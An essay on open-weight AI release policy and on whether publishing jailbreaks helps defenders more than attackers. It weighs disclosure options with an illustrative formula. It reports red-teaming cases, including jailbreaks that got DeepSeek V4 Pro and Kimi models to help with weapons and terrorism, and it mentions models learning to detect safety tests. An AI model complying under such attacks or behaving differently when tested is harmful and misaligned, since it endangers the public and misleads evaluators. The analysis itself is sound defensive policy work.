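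Defenders can also use an open-weight model once it is released. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. Both could be right about different organisations. Hugging Face has engineers who could put GLM-5.2 to work within hours of an attack, but few hospitals have such staff.

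### Proposals for controlling release

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. According to Toh and Jain, it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act as they became more capable. GLM-5.3 is the kind of model the NTIA wanted the government to be ready for, but American oversight has focused mostly on closed models. By August 2026 the White House had a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that the scheme did not appear to cover open ones.

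The mildest proposal is staged release, in which a developer gives a few outsiders access before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues argue that this lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their plans while they still can. Z.ai did a short version of this when it tested GLM-5.3 with security partners for two weeks before publishing it. Two weeks is enough to find some faults in the model, but not to repair much of the software it could attack. A longer delay would help defenders more, but at a higher commercial cost to the developer.

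Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Since nobody has yet built refusals that reliably survive tampering, a developer of a highly capable model would probably have to show that the model isn't dangerous even without refusals.

Another approach is to put duties on the companies that host or distribute models. Toh and Jain propose registration, identity checks and usage monitoring for models of intermediate capability, through either hosted access or restricted downloads. This would cover the many people who can't run a large model themselves. It would do little about private users who already have the weights. Customers who chose an open-weight model for privacy would also lose some of that privacy.

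The strictest proposal is to forbid open release above a certain level of capability. Toh and Jain would rate AI systems on capability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety, and each system's highest rating would place it in one of three tiers. Developers could freely publish the weights of models in the lowest tier. Only vetted organisations could use models in the highest tier, and nobody could download them. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the tiers because a developer has an interest in rating its own model low.

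### What European law requires

The EU AI Act allows open-weight models and relaxes some of its rules for them. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare certain technical documents. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The Act withdraws this exemption from models that pose "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not the weights are public. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate others.

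A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of calculations is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a model can have hundreds of billions of parameters and still fall below the threshold. Toh and Jain consider compute a coarse measure that becomes less reliable as training gets more efficient, and would give more weight to tests of dangerous abilities.

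A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges developers will struggle to monitor open-weight models after release, and instead emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to companies that build on the models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but a fine can't retrieve weights that have already been published.

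### The case against restriction

Opponents argue that one country's controls can't stop a technology that developers elsewhere are giving away. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on securing computer systems. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who helped design US export controls, argue that restricting American models without a plan for foreign open ones leaves distribution to China and handicaps American defenders.

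The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, and lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published GLM-5.2 on June 16, while those restrictions were in force. SecureWorld describes GLM-5.2 as performing in the same range as Fable 5 at finding bugs, but UK AISI's broader tests put it months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.2 was therefore not a full substitute for Fable 5, but its release showed that the US government had no comparable power over a Chinese developer.

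The argument is weaker against restrictions meant only to delay release. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so if the main ones held back their weights for six months, defenders would gain most of that time even if every model eventually became public. But getting them all to agree is difficult. Özcan and colleagues note that without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

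The other main objection is that restrictions concentrate power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers this the best argument for open models, according to newsroomamerica.com's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). If only a few companies controlled the most capable systems, they and their governments could decide who used them and on what terms, as Fable 5's customers discovered in June. Yet Seger and colleagues have also recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models, according to Toh and Jain. The two positions are compatible if a restriction covers only a few dangerous models and people can still download the rest. But a fixed threshold will cover more models each year as they improve.

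The value of a restriction also depends on the danger. Software companies can fix a flaw and distribute the fix within weeks, so a delay of a few months can prevent damage. Protecting a population against a new pathogen takes much longer and may not be possible in advance, which makes a short delay less useful and a mistaken release more serious. UK AISI's estimate of the lag covers only cybersecurity, so it can't show how much time there would be to prepare for a biological threat.

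## Does publishing attack methods help defenders more than attackers?

When researchers publish a way past a model's safeguards, they may push developers to fix the weakness, but they also give the method to anyone who wants to misuse the model.

### How researchers disclose software flaws

Security researchers have spent about three decades working out how to handle this problem in ordinary software. Their usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutions that support this practice. Coordination centres pass reports between researchers and companies, a public catalogue gives flaws standard names, and many companies pay for reports through bug bounty programmes. The EU requires software manufacturers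 to have a disclosure process, and the US requires its civilian agencies to have one. Studies cited in the paper found that disclosure by outsiders improved security and greatly sped up the release of fixes.

AI models don't fit this practice well. A model may refuse a request several times and then answer it, so it can be hard to tell whether a developer has fixed a flaw. The provider of a closed model can also change it without telling anyone, so researchers may be unable to reproduce the original finding. Longpre and colleagues count only two flaws related to machine learning in the public catalogue.

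### When publication reduces misuse

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from software security without checking that they apply. They were responding to a dispute about releasing text generators. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. A University of Washington team instead released the code for building Grover, a model designed to write fake news. The team reasoned that malicious people could easily build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to understand the threat, and that secrecy is a poor form of security. A researcher could give the same reasons for publishing a jailbreak.

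Whether those reasons hold depends on who gains more from publication. Attackers gain little from a published method if they already know it, would soon find it themselves, or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain little if they already know about the problem, no good fix exists, or the fix is hard to distribute.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the method but not to discover it. Who falls into that zone depends on what is published. A description of a new idea helps experts who had not thought of it. Working code mainly helps people with much less skill, because an expert could have written it from the description.

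Their comparison of software with door locks shows why it matters how easily a flaw can be fixed. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and install it automatically over the internet. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, one building at a time. Locksmiths accused the researcher, who came from computer security, of being irresponsible.

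The provider of a closed model can respond to a jailbreak by updating one filter for all its customers, much as a vendor patches a software flaw. The developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak there is more like a flaw in a physical lock. But a building's owner wants the lock repaired, while someone running an open-weight model may not want the jailbreak fixed.

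Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, mainly because AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a voice they recognise. This reason applies less to jailbreaks, which exploit a weakness in a model or a filter. The framework is still useful for jailbreaks, but its pessimistic conclusion does not necessarily apply to them.

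### The case for publishing

The most direct benefit of publishing an attack is that developers can fix the weakness it exploits. A private report also makes this possible, but a company can ignore one with few consequences. When an attack is public, the company's customers and regulators can learn about it too, which gives the company a stronger reason to act.

Publishing attack methods also makes safety evaluations more trustworthy. According to a 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal, hundreds of public benchmarks measure what AI models can do, but almost nothing systematic measures whether they are safe. Developers test safety privately, against standards they choose, and don't have to publish the results. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, US agencies must develop a benchmarking process, but it will be classified.

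A safety test that doesn't include an attack can be badly misleading. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for help with terrorism, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. Under three different attacks, it complied with 98% to 100% of the requests in every subject and kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. A developer could truthfully advertise that the model refused every direct request, and a customer would have no reason to suspect that attacks could make it comply.

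Outsiders also discovered through published attacks that tamper-resistant training was weaker than its inventors had reported. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that a science of open-weight safety will need open methods and evaluations as well as open weights.

Another argument for publishing is that attackers would find the method anyway. Two of the attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro were new, and Struppek and colleagues estimate that an attacker without advanced knowledge of machine learning could develop them in about 45 and 150 minutes. If new methods can be found that quickly, keeping one secret gives little protection. Some people may not need a special technique. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes tests from February 2026 in which researchers posed as lone attackers interested in biological weapons and explosives, and ordinary conversation was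 often enough to get dangerous answers.

### The case against

Someone using a published attack method doesn't need the time or skill to find one. The third attack on DeepSeek V4 Pro was a public jailbreak that took about 15 minutes of effort, and the same text worked on request after request. Publication saves attackers little effort when a model is already easy to break, but much more against the best-defended closed systems, where a UK AISI expert needed more than seven hours to develop a new jailbreak.

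Fixes may also come slowly or not at all. A long delay between publishing an attack and fixing the flaw is normal for open-weight models, at least for copies on private machines, whereas in other software it means the usual process has failed.

Another jailbreak may teach researchers very little. Once three attacks have succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Pro almost every time, a fourth of the same kind would hardly change anyone's opinion of the model's safety. Researchers learn more from an attack that reveals a different kind of weakness or defeats a defence that developers were relying on.

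The speed with which people copy a published method is also weak evidence that attackers would have found it by themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe note that many people may be able to recreate a model from a research paper even though very few could have had the original idea. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that OpenAI's caution was futile, but they were copying a model that OpenAI had already partly published.

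Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common version of the argument, that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. If five teams find the same jailbreak and each publishes because it expects the others to, the method becomes public even if all five would have preferred to keep it private. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tell researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. On this view, a researcher should consider the chance that attackers will discover the method or get it from one another, but not the chance that colleagues will publish it.

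### A simple model of the trade-off

These considerations fit into a short formula:

net benefit of publishing = sD − (1 − r)A

- s is the share of affected systems whose operators fix them.
- D is the harm averted if all of them are fixed.
- r is the chance that attackers would find the method anyway.
- A is the harm that publication adds if they would not have found it.

In this example with invented numbers, D and A are both 10 and r is 0.5. For a flaw in a closed service, where s is 0.9, the net benefit of publishing is 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = +4. For a flaw in an open-weight model, where s is only 0.1, it is 1 − 5 = −4. But if r is 0.95, meaning attackers would almost certainly have had the method anyway, the net benefit of publishing the open-weight flaw is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5.

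In this model, publishing is worthwhile when s exceeds (1 − r)A/D. If D equals A and r is 0.5, operators must fix more than half of the affected systems. If they fix none, publishing can't meet this condition, and a researcher would need another reason to publish, such as warning people who are choosing a model.

The −4 may overstate the harm of publishing a flaw in an open-weight model, because the formula treats A as fixed. Anyone who has the weights can already remove the refusals, so a published jailbreak adds less to what a capable attacker can do, which lowers A. If A is 1 instead of 10, publishing the flaw gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 even when r is 0.5. A is probably not zero, because the jailbreak still helps people who use the model through a host and can't change its weights.

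The +4 for closed services may also be too high, because the formula leaves out the chance that defenders would find the flaw themselves. OpenAI, for example, runs large automated searches for jailbreaks in its own models. If there is a 50% chance that the provider would have found and fixed the flaw just as quickly without publication, then publication averts only half as much harm on average, and the result falls from +4 to 4.5 − 5 = −0.5.

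The formula also leaves out time. A fix that arrives after a day is worth more than one that arrives after a year, and developers may use a published attack to train later models even if they can't repair the current one. The formula also omits the drawbacks of a fix, such as a stricter filter blocking harmless requests. Researchers have no reliable measurements of D, A or r, so the formula is more useful for showing which facts matter than for settling a particular case.

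### Weaknesses that several models share

A published attack can also affect models that its author never tested. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson, 2023) describes automated attacks. Longpre and colleagues cite it as evidence that a single flaw can affect many general-purpose systems at once.

Attackers have a reason to practise on open-weight models, because an attack that works on one may also work on a closed model with the same weakness. On a private machine they can try as often as they like, and no provider will notice the failed attempts or close their accounts. Some overlap in weaknesses is likely because developers train refusal in broadly similar ways. FAR.AI's fine-tuning experiments undermined an open-weight model and three closed ones. But an attack that gets past a closed model's refusals still has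 to get past its filters, which the attacker could not practise on.

That protection is weaker if the filter is public too. The Grover team also built a detector for machine-written news. When they used it to screen Grover's articles in advance, the articles that passed were harder for a detector to catch later, unless that detector had been trained on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. Open-weight guard models carry the same risk, and their developers have to weigh it against the value of letting every operator run one.

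When several systems share a weakness, s depends on how many of them get fixed. Suppose a flaw affects four closed services and one open-weight model, all equally important. If the closed providers fix 90% of their systems and 10% of the open-weight copies get a fix, s is (4 × 0.9 + 0.1)/5 = 0.74. With the earlier numbers, publishing gives a net benefit of 7.4 − 5 = 2.4. A researcher who privately tells all five developers averts 7.4 of harm without giving attackers the method. Telling only one closed provider, which then keeps the flaw secret, averts 1.8.

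Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports of flaws with their competitors. The person who finds a flaw therefore has to identify and contact every affected company. Otherwise, publication may be the only way the other companies hear of it.

### What happened after three disclosures

Anthropic's response to the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 shows how quickly a closed provider can act. Within three weeks of the US government's directive, the company had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that all eight it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

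In the formula, s was about 0.99 and A was close to zero. But D must also have been close to zero, since blocking help that people can get from many other models averts little harm. The fix made the filter flag more harmless coding requests, so it may have hindered legitimate users more than attackers. The case is good evidence that a closed provider can repair a jailbreak within weeks, though it doesn't show that this repair prevented much misuse.

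DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what can happen when a method is public but nobody acts on it. The 15-minute jailbreak had been circulating on social media since DeepSeek V3.2, an earlier model, and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged. Struppek and colleagues present this as a risk inherent in open weights, yet they ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own API. DeepSeek could have screened those requests or trained the new model against the method, so the API remained vulnerable because of DeepSeek's choices, not because the weights were open.

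The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that an even older jailbreak, public for three years, also got past V4 Pro's refusals in tests by the Singapore laboratory Neo Research. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted it. This suggests that publishing a jailbreak gives developers a chance to protect later models but doesn't ensure that they do. However, the two models may have resisted because their safety training was better in general, not because anyone had trained them against that jailbreak.

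Resistance to an old attack doesn't make a model secure. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 and another Moonshot model, K3 Swarm, to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24.com article based on BBC reporting, reports that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later, then published a blog post on September 12, 47 days after the first email. According to Mindgard, Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment that month.

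Moonshot then said that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was conducting an internal review. It also told Mindgard that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in internal testing. That may be true without answering Mindgard's finding, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's perfect score on direct requests shows. The episode supports the argument that outside attention makes companies respond, although Moonshot has so far offered a review and a conversation rather than a fix.

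Mindgard also believed that attackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the model's computing infrastructure and connect to the internet. Moonshot could fix that kind of problem on its own servers, as a software company would, but it could not fix the refusals in every downloaded copy of the model. A single report can therefore contain one flaw that suits coordinated disclosure and another that doesn't.

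### Four ways to disclose

Researchers can release the full method immediately, release it after a delay, report it privately, or publish their results without the working tools. The table compares these options using the same invented numbers, with D and A at 10 and r at 0.5. It assumes that developers act on every report, that fixed systems are safe from the method when it becomes public, and that leaving out the tools reduces A from 10 to 3. In the last row, the researcher also sends the full method to the developer.

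| Option | Closed service (s = 0.9) | Open-weight model (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, immediately | +4 | −4 |
| Full method, after fixes | +8.5 | −3.5 |
| Private report only | +9 | +1 |
| Results without working tools | +7.5 | −0.5 |

Delaying publication cuts the added harm from 5 to 0.5 for the closed service, because only a tenth of the systems are still exposed when the method becomes public. For the open-weight model, nine-tenths of the copies remain exposed however long the researcher waits, so a delay helps little. A delay is more useful when testers find the flaw during a staged release, while the developer can still fix it in every copy.

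Private reporting scores highest partly because the table assumes that the developer always acts on reports. If a closed provider ignores half of its private reports, private reporting averages +4.5. Suppose the researcher instead sets a deadline and publishes when it expires. The result is +8.5 if the provider has already acted, and +4, the same as for immediate release, if publication forces it to act. The average is +6.25, so setting a deadline is better than never publishing.

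The table also leaves out the benefit of warning the public. If telling customers, hosts and regulators about an open-weight model's weakness prevented another 2 units of harm, publishing the results without tools would score +1.5, ahead of the private report's +1. A hospital choosing a model needs to know that an attack gets past the model's refusals nearly every time, but it doesn't need the text of the attack.

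FAR.AI follows a similar rule. It tells developers about flaws they can patch, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community so that companies and policymakers can make informed decisions. This is reasonable if sharing means reporting how badly a model fails, but publishing ready-made attacks would do the most harm for these flaws because nobody could block them.

If researchers withhold the tools, others can't easily check the result, and a developer can dismiss it. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the full method to a few trusted testers, such as a government institute, who can confirm the finding. They can also build defensive tools and publish those first, as Shevlane and Dafoe suggest.

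A researcher deciding whether to publish a working jailbreak could use Anthropic's proposed severity scale to estimate how much worse the jailbreak would become if it were public.

### One report for many developers

All the private options depend on a report reaching someone who can act on it, and often it doesn't. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know the systems existed. Only three accept anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations. One collects as many as 53 pieces of information, while another has seven fields. The paper links this confusion to a poor reporting culture, in which people post many jailbreaks on social media.

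The forms also fail to collect information that developers need. The same model may run in a chat app, through an API or inside another company's product, but most forms have a field for the model's name and none for where it was running. Only two have a field for whether the reporter has made the flaw public or is about to, which recipients say is critical for deciding what to fix first.

FLARE-AI is the team's attempt to solve this with a single form. The form has six required questions and adds others depending on the answers. For example, someone reporting a flaw that malicious people could exploit gets questions that someone reporting an accident does not. The system then produces a standard, machine-readable report, which the reporter can send to dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, as Longpre and others had recommended in 2025.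 CERT, a long-established centre for coordinating software disclosure, helped design it, along with Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Such a system would help most with flaws that several closed services share, because it raises s without making the method public. It could also help protect hosted open-weight models if reports reached the companies hosting them.

When a reporter sends a working attack to dozens of recipients, any of them could leak it. FLARE-AI reduces this risk, but doesn't remove it, by letting the reporter choose who receives a report and by not storing reports centrally. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI also can't make a company respond, so it might not have got Mindgard a quicker reply from Moonshot.

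### Protection for outside testers

Researchers who test a closed model risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Researchers also feared lawsuits.

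These risks affect what researchers study and whom they tell. Longpre and colleagues report, from their own experience and that of their peers, that some researchers chose safer subjects, delayed publication or shared findings only with close contacts. Researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release findings, methods or the prompts themselves. Excessive caution can therefore keep a flaw from the people who could fix it, even though nobody has decided that secrecy is the best policy.

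The 2024 paper proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for this testing. To keep malicious users from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or non-profits decide which researchers qualify, or give suspended researchers a clear way to appeal.

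Security research provides a precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department issued guidance that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing designed to avoid harm and used mainly to improve security. But the guidance doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It also concerns security flaws, while Longpre and colleagues wanted protection for a wider range of safety research, including attempts to get a model to produce content its provider forbids.

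Some companies have since given testers more ways to report flaws. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it launched a programme for security researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks and announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Programmes like this help if their rules let researchers publish eventually. If a company can withdraw protection from anyone who publishes without its permission, it can keep an embarrassing flaw secret by never giving permission. A fixed deadline after which researchers can publish without permission would prevent that.

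Researchers who study open-weight models on their own machines don't depend on a provider's permission in this way, because nobody can suspend their access. But they may still break the law if they collect evidence that a model can generate sexual images of children, because possessing such images, even synthetic ones, is a crime in many places. FLARE-AI directs people with such cases to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material itself.
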